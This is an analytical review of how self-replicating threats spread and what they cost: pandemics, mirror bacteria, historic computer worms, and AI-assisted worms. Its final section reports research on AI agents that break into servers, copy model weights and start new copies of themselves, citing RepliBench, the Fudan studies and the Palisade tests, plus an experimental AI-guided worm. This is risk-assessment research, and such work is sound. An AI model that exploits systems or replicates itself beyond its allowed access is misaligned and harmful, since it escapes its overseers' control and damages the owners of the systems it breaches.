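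Vaccines and preparedness cost far less than the pandemic. KFF, a health policy organization, calculated that the federal government had spent about $25 billion on 1.2 billion doses from Pfizer and Moderna by late 2022, or about one six-hundredth of the estimated U.S. loss. In 2021 an independent panel advising the G20 asked for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding for preparedness. That minimum is about one-thousandth of the same loss.

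Most of the defender's cost was therefore the damage, which the cost ratio leaves out. If a comparable pandemic has a 2 percent chance of happening in any given year, the expected American loss is $320 billion a year. The G20 panel's $15 billion would pay for itself by preventing 5 percent of that loss, even if an attacker could launch a pandemic for $1 million and the cost ratio strongly favored the attacker.

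COVID-19 is not known to have been an attack, so there is no attacker's spending to put into a ratio. *The New Bioweapons* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) notes that it remains unclear whether the virus came from scientific research or from contact with wildlife, and neither would be a deliberate release. The figures show only what a contagious disease can cost a poorly prepared society.

Governments have not consistently supported spending on biodefense. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a review of American biodefense funding, describes a Trump administration budget request that would cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by about $5.4 billion, or roughly half. The request would also cut $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished drugs and vaccines for emergencies.

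### Why few attackers have used contagious agents

Attackers have rarely used contagious agents, although these seem cheap for the damage they do, partly because biological weapons are difficult to develop. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, and it turned to the nerve agent sarin instead. The agents it tried, anthrax and botulinum toxin, do not spread from person to person, and contagious weapons are harder to develop. The Soviet biological weapons program succeeded in making weapons, but it employed tens of thousands of researchers (Esvelt, 2026, *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*).

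Another reason is that nobody can control how far a contagious agent will spread, which makes it of little use for winning territory or forcing concessions. A general who orders a missile strike, by contrast, knows roughly what it will hit. When President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, he described the consequences of such weapons as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable.

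The attacker's own side may also catch the disease. In a report on biotechnology in warfare, RAND observes that until recent advances, states usually considered biological weapons too likely to harm their own side. The agents that spread best carry the highest risk, and they also have the most extreme loss ratios.

The risk of harming one's own population does not deter everyone. According to Esvelt, the Soviet Union developed a weaponized strain of smallpox even though its leaders accepted that using it would probably harm Soviet citizens too. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the city of Aralsk led to an emergency lockdown and vaccination campaign. Researchers later linked the outbreak to a test of the weapon on an island in the Aral Sea. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year, but it continued its program and concealed the outbreak for decades.

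Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. The historical record partly supports them, because the obstacles are serious and most attackers have found easier ways to kill people. But that record mostly covers states with populations to protect and small groups without much skill, so it provides less evidence about a capable group that does not care who gets sick.

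### Whether restraint belongs in the measure

Self-infection can be added to the attacker's side of the calculation. If the attacker spends F on the weapon and its own side loses B, the attacker's total cost is

F + w × B

where w is the weight that the attacker gives to its own side's losses. Suppose a pathogen costs $10 million to develop and the resulting pandemic costs the world $10 trillion, with 4 percent of the losses falling on the attacker's own country. B is then $400 billion, and other countries lose $9.6 trillion.

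| Attacker | w | Attacker's total cost | Others' losses per dollar of that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government that fully counts its citizens' losses | 1 | $400 billion | 24 |
| Government that counts a tenth of them | 0.1 | $40 billion | 240 |
| Group that does not care | 0 | $10 million | 960,000 |

The pathogen and the defenses against it are the same in every row. There is still a good argument for including w × B, and Glaser and Kaufmann's condition about acceptable losses already gives it some support. A weapon that would devastate the country using it gives that country little reason to strike first, however much damage it does elsewhere.

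But this kind of restraint can disappear without any change in the defender's position. A government could quietly vaccinate its own population, which would reduce B to almost nothing. A Hoover Institution report on biosecurity warns that if biological weapons could one day distinguish between groups of people, one of Nixon's three reasons for giving them up would be weaker. Restraint also doesn't prevent accidents, as the outbreak in Aralsk showed.

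The cost and damage of an attack are better assessed separately from whether a particular attacker would go through with it, because a single number that combined them would be wrong for both. Cost and damage depend on technology and preparation. The attacker's decision also depends on w, which can be close to one for a democracy and zero for a cult that wants the world to end.

Restraint matters for policy even though it is distinct from the offense-defense balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in political institutions that build alliances, investigate dangers and neutralize threats. Treaties, inspections and intelligence work can prevent attacks even when the technology favors attackers. But a treaty without effective inspections may fail, as the Biological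 Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union violated it.

### The case that biology could favor defense

According to a newer argument, defenders have a physical advantage that is left out of the usual comparisons. An attacker might design an almost unlimited range of pathogens, but *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* points out that every one that targets people has to enter a human body. Esvelt expects vaccines and drugs to fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. A filter is much harder to design around because it traps particles regardless of the biology inside them.

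*The four pillars*, an essay that sets out a defense plan on this basis, gives priority to the air people breathe, because lungs have a large surface, people can't stop breathing for long, and rich countries have already made most water-borne disease rare. The essay compares the cost of several kinds of breathing protection. In the table, a protection factor of 100 means one particle in a hundred gets through.

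| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day over six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

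Reusable respirators look like the best value. They cost no more per day than disposable N95s, last six months on one filter, and can be stored for more than ten years. Between 12 and 45 million Americans would probably need protection to keep power, water, hospitals and other essential services running while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, less than the cost of one B-2 bomber.

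The plan sets a more ambitious target of 30 million respirators for under $500 million by the end of 2027. That is less than $17 each, below the range in the table. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5, so the target may be possible, but $1.5 billion is a safer estimate at current prices.

If both people in a contact wear a respirator with a factor of 100 that also filters the air they breathe out, the exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. This sounds like enough to stop anything, but people take respirators off to eat and sleep. If they are properly worn by both people in a share w of all contacts (w now means wearing, not weight), and infection risk is proportional to exposure, the reproduction number becomes

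R × (1 − w + w/10,000)

If R is 3, respirators have to cover 66.7 percent of contacts to bring it below one, and masks with a protection factor of only 10 have to cover 67.3 percent. How often people wear protection therefore matters far more for stopping an epidemic than how good the protection is. The better equipment is for workers who can't avoid infected people and need to stay healthy.

Buildings can also be protected, which helps when people are not wearing protective equipment. *Lighting The Way* (Huang, 2025) describes far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), which has wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometers, as able to kill germs while being safe for people in the room. *Exploring Far-UVC* cites a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. American health authorities recommend at least five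 air changes an hour for workplaces, and operating rooms have about 20.

Those two figures are consistent if ventilation was already changing the air three times an hour, because the lamps would then have raised the total from 3 to 187 and left 1.6 percent of the original concentration. In a room that already had 20 air changes an hour, the same lamps would leave about 10 percent. A chamber test also can't show how many infections the lamps would prevent in an office, where people talk face to face and breathe each other's air before the light can work.

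The cost estimates for cleaner air are much less certain. A comment on *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* cites an unpublished study in which one additional air change cost about $14 with germicidal ultraviolet light and $136 with ventilation. The same comment quotes an assessment by two research and advocacy groups, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, that current systems are too expensive for large-scale use but could become much cheaper. In a discussion of *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, one participant calculates that both ordinary filters and far-UVC provide clean air much more cheaply than ultraviolet lamps inside ventilation ducts. Filters are probably the better purchase for most buildings today, because they are already on sale and people understand them.

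Emergency measures might be even cheaper. *The four pillars* suggests triethylene glycol, a vapor that seems to kill airborne pathogens and to be very safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough each year to treat all of its industrial floor space continuously. The essay recommends further studies of its safety and effectiveness, which should be done before anyone relies on it.

These measures help only if people know they need them. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. The proposed solution is to collect samples regularly and sequence all the genetic material in them, without choosing in advance what to look for. An initial program is estimated to cost less than $100 million a year. The goal is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world is infected. If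 infections double every three days, that means detecting it by the time 0.1 percent of people have been infected.

That is already about eight million people. Nine more doublings, which take 27 days, would bring the total to half of the world's population, so even if the goal is met, governments have no time to argue about whether the signal is real. The response to COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that they would use the time well. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test of existing American monitoring systems and examines why they failed.

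The whole physical program, apart from vaccines and drugs, might cost under $1 billion to set up. Even twenty times that would be tiny next to $16 trillion. But these numbers come from people who want governments to adopt the plan, and no country has tried it at full scale. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* adds that the federal government's advanced research program for medical emergencies does not cover air filtration, far-UVC or better respirators. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, worry that AI will improve attackers' abilities faster than anyone can build physical defenses. The case for a defensive advantage is strong in principle, but defenders do not have that advantage now.

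### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be the hardest test of physical defenses. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium.

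In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* and in a longer technical report. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes their main concern: mirror bacteria could evade immune defenses and cause disease in people, other animals and plants. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create such bacteria themselves, according to a release about the paper.

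Besides spreading from person to person, mirror bacteria might multiply in soil or water, where the microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. In that case, protecting a certain share of people would not bring R below one, and staying away from the sick would not be enough. *The four pillars* expresses less confidence that respirators with a protection factor of 100 would protect people outdoors, since there is no infected person whose breath a second mask could filter. In worst-case estimates, the bacteria spread worldwide within several months.

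The nutrients that mirror bacteria could use are relatively scarce in nature, which might keep their numbers down. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the opposing view that a lack of predators might let them expand anyway. Settling this by experiment would require making the bacteria.

The fixed cost is currently the main protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that creating mirror life is not technically feasible and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away, even with large investments. American funding has been small. In 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, for work toward mirror cells.

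The risk of self-infection should restrain the use of mirror bacteria more than that of any other agent, because no government could expect its own people, crops and livestock to be spared. Much of the worry is therefore about accidents. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (2025) that it could be "devastating for the entire world" if mirror bacteria unintentionally got out of control.

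The 2024 paper called for a moratorium and a public discussion of what research should continue. Since then, the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have held meetings or talks on the subject. RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which recommends working with other scientific powers, especially China. It argues that secrecy would be impractical and destabilizing, and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues published *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, also at RAND.

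The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria do not believe anyone is now trying to make them. That makes an agreement easier to reach than it was for smallpox or anthrax, because no country would have to give up a weapon it had already built.

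## Computer worms

People have rarely attacked with contagious pathogens, but they have released harmful computer worms many times since 1988. Worms therefore provide the best record of what self-replicating attacks cost, how far they spread and what stops them.

### How a worm spreads

Each copy of a worm looks for another machine, gains access to it and installs a new copy, which does the same. It usually gains access with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software. Some worms instead need a person to open an email attachment, which slows them down because many people don't. Not all worms have a payload, the part that does deliberate damage, for example by encrypting files.

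Suppose each copy makes k attempts per second, each attempt has a chance v of infecting a new machine, and an infected machine stays infectious for t seconds. Early in the outbreak,

R = k × v × t

If owners are slow to clean their machines, the doubling time is about ln 2 / (k × v).

Code Red (2001) and Slammer (2003) both tried internet addresses at random, so these formulas fit them well. Out of roughly 4.3 billion addresses, Code Red infected about 359,000 machines and Slammer at least 75,000, so each Slammer attempt was less likely to succeed. But Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. These figures imply that each copy of Slammer made about 4,700 attempts a second and each copy of Code Red about four. To keep R below one, defenders would have had to cut off each infected machine within about 53 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for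 Slammer.

If each infected machine had spread Slammer for an hour, the worm's R would have been about 290. Stopping the outbreak would then have required patching more than 99.6 percent of machines.

Slower worms can be much closer to the threshold. In *Understanding Mutable Internet Pathogens*, Butler and McDaniel simulated a stealthy worm on a network of 500 machines. A cure rate of 0.04 kept the outbreak small, but at 0.03 the worm eventually infected the whole network.

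### Five worms and what stopped them

The table compares five well-known worms. The figures for the two 2017 worms come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | Damage | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris, 1988 | About 6,000 | Most within a day | $100,000 to $10 million | Administrators disconnected machines and shared fixes |
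| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | Doubled every 37 minutes | No reliable estimate | A built-in timer ended the first wave |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | No reliable estimate | Full networks and a shortage of new hosts, then filtering |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 | Doubled every 1.2 hours | $1 billion to $4 billion | A researcher triggered its kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 670,000 | Minutes to hours within a company | About $10 billion | It could not spread between unconnected networks |

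Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm on November 2, 1988. It had no destructive payload, and each copy checked whether its target was already infected. But Morris worried that administrators would fake an infection to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. Programmers at several universities worked out fixes within about a day, although some sites had disconnected from the network and couldn't receive them. The worm infected around 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure is a rough guess.

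Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading after the 19th of the month and attack the White House website instead. The main outbreak happened on July 19, so the copies stopped looking for new victims that night.

The Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to stop. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explained that its copies did not wait for replies from the machines they contacted, so each could send as fast as its processor and connection allowed. Their paper *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* reports that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If the early growth rate had continued until few uninfected vulnerable machines remained, this would have taken less than three minutes.

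Congestion explains most of the difference. Paxson and Moore found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that the standard model of exponential growth fits only about the first 40 seconds. Moore explains in CU Times' *Fifteen Minutes of Infamy* (2003) that the worm "basically clogged the available bandwidth and interfered with its own growth". The slowdown gave defenders perhaps seven extra minutes, too few for people to do anything useful. Network operators blocked the worm's traffic only after it had infected nearly every machine it could.

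Slammer had no payload either, but its traffic alone disrupted some bank networks, most notably Bank of America's cash machines. SpaceDaily quotes Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The worm's author therefore limited the damage by choosing what to include, and erasing the drives would have cost the author almost nothing more.

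WannaCry, which North Korea released on May 12, 2017, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Before encrypting anything, each copy checked whether a meaningless web address was active, and stopped if it was. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and most new copies then did no damage. Some networks blocked the address because they associated it with the worm, unintentionally leaving their machines at risk. The attackers' accounts received about $250,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage.

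### How NotPetya escaped its target

Russian state hackers released the NotPetya worm on June 27, 2017, to damage Ukraine. It entered firms' networks through an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. The worm then spread within each firm's network but not across the open internet, which should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine.

Some of those networks extended abroad. The shipping company Maersk had the program on a single computer in its Ukrainian office, and the worm nearly wiped all of the company's data worldwide. One crucial server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The worm also hit many Russian companies. It could steal passwords from unpatched machines and use them to infect patched ones, so a few neglected computers could expose a whole company.

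About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but Ukraine's finance minister put the country's losses at 0.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $560 million, about a twentieth of the estimated global damage. Comparing Russia's spending with Ukraine's would therefore miss most of the harm. Russia has not released a similar worm since, and Halstead and Righetti think the damage to its own companies may be part of the reason.

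### What the 2017 worms cost and could have cost

Halstead and Righetti base their estimate of NotPetya's damage mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. The study added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies and compared their customers with similar firms that had no connection to the attack. The customers lost a further $7.3 billion. The total may be too high, because some of the lost business went to competitors, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A second method, which scales up the Ukrainian minister's figure, gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust this method less and settle on about $10 billion, or roughly $17,000 per infected machine.

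There is less evidence about the cost of WannaCry. Applying the same cost per machine gives an upper limit of about $4 billion. Extrapolating from the costs to English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but requires many assumptions.

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch, NotPetya's developers could have let it spread between networks, and either group could have used a flaw that had no patch. Without the patch, around 400 million machines would have been vulnerable to WannaCry. At its early growth rate, it would have reached them all in another 13 hours. Assuming a constant cost per machine, the damage would have been almost $4 trillion.

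Halstead and Righetti reject that figure, and they are right to. Growth slows as hosts run out, and defenders would have disconnected machines. A company that has already shut down also loses little more when the worm reaches the rest of its computers. Their other estimates are lower:

- If the whole world had lost the same share of GDP as Ukraine, the damage would have been $408 billion.
- Replacing 5 percent of the world's two billion computers, the share reportedly destroyed in Ukraine, would have cost $50 billion at $500 each. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which looks like an arithmetic error.)
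- The insurer Lloyd's estimated $85 billion to $193 billion for three scenarios in which a worm spreads by email and encrypts between 30 and 73 million computers.

They conclude that the worst case was on the order of $100 billion. That would take about six million infections at NotPetya's cost per machine, or about 38 million at the Lloyd's cost of $2,600. Both figures are less than a tenth of the number of machines that were vulnerable to WannaCry, so the estimate seems reasonable. Security has improved since 2017, and Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

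### The exploit as a fixed cost

Both 2017 worms relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012 and used for spying. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite" for exploits like this one, which work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely with extensive control of the machine, and affect more than ten million systems.

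NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue. A team of one to five people would have cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000. Brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable exploits, while a payload like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. The exploit therefore accounts for much of the fixed cost of a worm. If we guess that NotPetya cost $1 million, including the exploit, its loss ratio would have been around 10,000.

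The timing of the attacks is better evidence than the prices. On April 14, 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. WannaCry followed within a month and NotPetya within three. Halstead and Righetti's data include no other major worms between 2009 and 2023. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down after it attracted press attention.

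But a leaked exploit was not enough for most attackers. Thousands of individual hackers could download EternalBlue, and none of them produced a worm on the scale of WannaCry before most machines had the patch. WannaCry contained serious mistakes even though a state had built it. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median forecaster gave an individual professional hacker a 0.5 percent chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, and only a 7 percent chance of completing the rest of the worm if the hacker already had an exploit.

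The leak may also have mattered because it gave Russia an exploit it had much less reason to save, since the exploit was already public and Microsoft had patched it. Russia could probably have developed its own exploit, but using it in a worm would have revealed it and ruined it for spying.

### Why individuals stopped launching large worms

Halstead and Righetti analyze the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. Thirteen appeared by the end of 2004, and individuals definitely or probably released eight of those. Criminal groups released the next two, in 2007 and 2008, and states released the last two. The damage figures behind the list are unreliable, and some of those for early worms may be more than ten times too high. But infection counts are also evidence of how far the early worms spread. ILOVEYOU, which its author apparently released to prove his skill,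 infected about 50 million machines.

Most early worms spread by email, which better filters made much harder. If a worm emails 50 people from each infected machine and a tenth of them open the attachment, R is 5. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the messages lowers R to 0.5. In 2003 Microsoft introduced new email filters and began publishing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent.

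These changes also increased the work needed to build a worm that could spread. ILOVEYOU took an estimated two person-weeks, and Sasser, a 2004 worm that spread without any action by users, took about two person-months. WannaCry and NotPetya probably each took at least a person-year of highly skilled work, including the exploits. Modern systems isolate programs from one another, so an attacker may now need three or four exploits in a row to do what EternalBlue did alone. The highest price one broker offered for exploits rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, although this may be partly because exploits became more profitable to use.

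A change in motives explains part of the decline. The criminals behind the 2008 worm Conficker infected about ten million machines but hardly used them, because the worm had attracted too much attention from the authorities. Targeted theft has also been far more profitable for North Korea than WannaCry was. This explanation works less well for individuals. There are tens of thousands of professional hackers and perhaps a million hobbyists. Some of them probably still want to cause chaos or show off, but they can probably no longer do it with worms.

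The decline is the best evidence that defenders can raise the fixed cost of a first release. Their cost per machine was also low, because one company could change the default settings on hundreds of millions of computers.

### How the barrier can fail

Code Red, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all used flaws that already had patches. Code Red came a month after the patch for its flaw, and Slammer came six months after. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and NotPetya came 105 days after the same patch. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch.

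Patching has become faster. In 2021, owners of Microsoft Exchange email servers patched 92 percent of them within 23 days, though they probably hurried because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Even at that pace, widely used software leaves many targets. If owners had patched 92 percent of the 400 million machines vulnerable to WannaCry, 32 million would have remained exposed, about 140 times as many as it infected.

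The high fixed cost also applies only to whoever develops the exploit first. Slammer's author borrowed code from a published exploit, and North Korea got EternalBlue for free after the Shadow Brokers gave away their stolen tools. The group had tried to auction the tools for $560 million in 2016, but received bids of about $1,000 because buyers didn't know what they would get or whether they would get anything.

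### If AI removed the bottleneck

AI could have an effect similar to a leak's, except that it could keep supplying new exploits. Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

Their model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group, p is the probability that its members are capable of an attack multiplied by the probability that at least one of them is willing. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

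1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − p5)

and multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss. With the authors' median estimates, the chance is about 4 percent a year without new AI capabilities. If AI only raises professional hackers' chance of developing an exploit to 25 percent, the result is about 6 percent, because most of them would still fail to build the rest of the worm. If AI also does the rest for them, it is about 25 percent. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the whole job. It probably would, since writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general programming ability.

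The formula treats everyone in a group as equally capable, and the authors say they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately. It also leaves out attackers who use someone else's exploit, as both of the 2017 attackers did.

Halstead and Righetti also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first round, in mid-2025, had 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The second, that winter, had 4 experts and 13 superforecasters. The table shows the first round's median forecasts for 2026.

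| Estimate for 2026 | Experts, without AI advance | Experts, with AI advance | Superforecasters, without | Superforecasters, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The risk rises three- to fivefold on both measures. The relative increase is more believable than the dollar amounts, because worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. Their own model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

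Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The questions were about a hypothetical event, so nobody can score most of the answers. They ask readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude, which is about as much precision as such a small survey can support.

Most respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or later, which already looks too late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. Anthropic initially gave access only to vetted organizations, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available version without safeguards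 would meet their condition.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense against worms

The same AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits and help defenders find flaws and write patches, but it has less effect on how quickly people install the patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better models to increase the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after release, while patches exist but many machines don't have them. During this period, a defender could lose even with the better AI.

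One way to shorten it is to give defenders the model first. Most respondents thought a four-month head start and safeguards against misuse would each reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much. Some doubted that four months was long enough, given how much software defenders have to check.

Over a longer period, developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release their software, an advantage attackers cannot match. Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. Removing flaws from new versions does little for machines that nobody upgrades. Most of WannaCry's victims were running Windows 7, which was almost eight years old, and Microsoft knew of no infections on Windows 10.

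## AI systems that copy themselves

In Halstead and Righetti's model of the risk from worms, AI helps someone build a worm, which then spreads like any other. An AI model can also take part in the spread. People use the term "self-replicating AI" for at least three kinds of system, whose numbers stop growing for different reasons.

An AI-guided worm uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it reaches. It stops spreading when the remaining machines have no flaws that the model can exploit.

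A self-copying model transfers its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to another computer and starts a new copy there. The weights fill very large files, and most computers can't run a capable model, so growth in the number of copies depends on how many suitable computers the model can get into.

A self-funding model earns money, through honest work or fraud, and uses it to rent computers for more copies. Its growth depends on income, because a copy that earns less than its rent has to shut down.

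*Personality Self-Replicators* discusses a lighter form of self-replication, in which an agent copies only the files that shape its behavior and keeps using a model that runs elsewhere. The files are small, but whoever runs the model can cut off the copies' access to it.

### Tests of separate skills

Researchers first tested the skills that replication requires one at a time. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave four simple agents twelve tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. (An agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running commands.) The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

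In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on a new computer and keeping it running. Five leading models succeeded on many parts of this process but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

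*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result on RepliBench was a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. A success meant at least one good result in ten tries, so a model with a 7 percent chance on each try could reach that rate. If four steps in a row each had a 7 percent chance, all four would work about once in 42,000 tries. RepliBench never required a model to complete the whole sequence.

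Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a stronger claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They tested two models from Meta and Alibaba that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Both models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique that also finds statistical gaps in the study, gives their success rates as 50 and 90 percent. In a second Fudan study in 2025, a model less than half the size of either succeeded 70 percent of the time when it had direct access to the target.

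The Fudan results show that fairly small models could already install themselves, but not that they could spread, because the researchers supplied the access that a real replicator would have to obtain.

### Breaking in and copying in one sequence

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested both halves together. Given a single instruction, an agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused the task.

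| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in only nine months because later models were better at copying the weights and getting the copy running. Opus 4 had already broken in every time, but it usually failed at one of those later steps. The test could not have measured an improvement in hacking, because the target had one simple flaw and no other defenses.

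The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. If Opus 4.6 started an outbreak this way, Qwen would carry out the next generation of attacks, and it succeeded against the same target only 19 percent of the time. The open-weight results are therefore better evidence about self-replication. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also installed Qwen, succeeded in 33 percent of runs, or 15 percent if refusals count as failures.

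The reproduction number, R, depends on both these success rates and how many targets each copy can try before someone shuts it down. If a copy succeeds against a third of its targets, R is above one as long as it can try more than three. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9 percent against a second target and 6 percent against a third group of targets. At 6 percent, each copy would need about 17 tries to produce one new copy on average. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies of copies were less capable.

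In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had set up each machine so the agent could find the next one.

Each of those computers had a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Renting a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. Few servers on the open internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory, but they did not test that step.

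### A worm that works out its own attacks

The worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) partly overcame this obstacle. It used an open-weight language model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and ran it only on captured machines with GPUs. The worm could also infect weaker machines, including smart devices, which sent their queries to a copy of the model elsewhere.

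The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average it found the flaw in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The 23.1 machines were 70 percent of the network. The paper mistakenly gives this share as 73.8 percent, which is their share of the machines whose flaws the worm had found. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies.

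Individual attempts to break in succeeded 44 percent of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable approach but made mistakes in the attack code. The worm still got into most machines because other copies kept trying after one had failed.

The number of infected machines grew linearly at first, not exponentially, and took about five days to reach half the network. The network's small size may partly explain the linear growth. Another likely reason is that the main experiments ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so each new copy added requests without adding much computing power to handle them.

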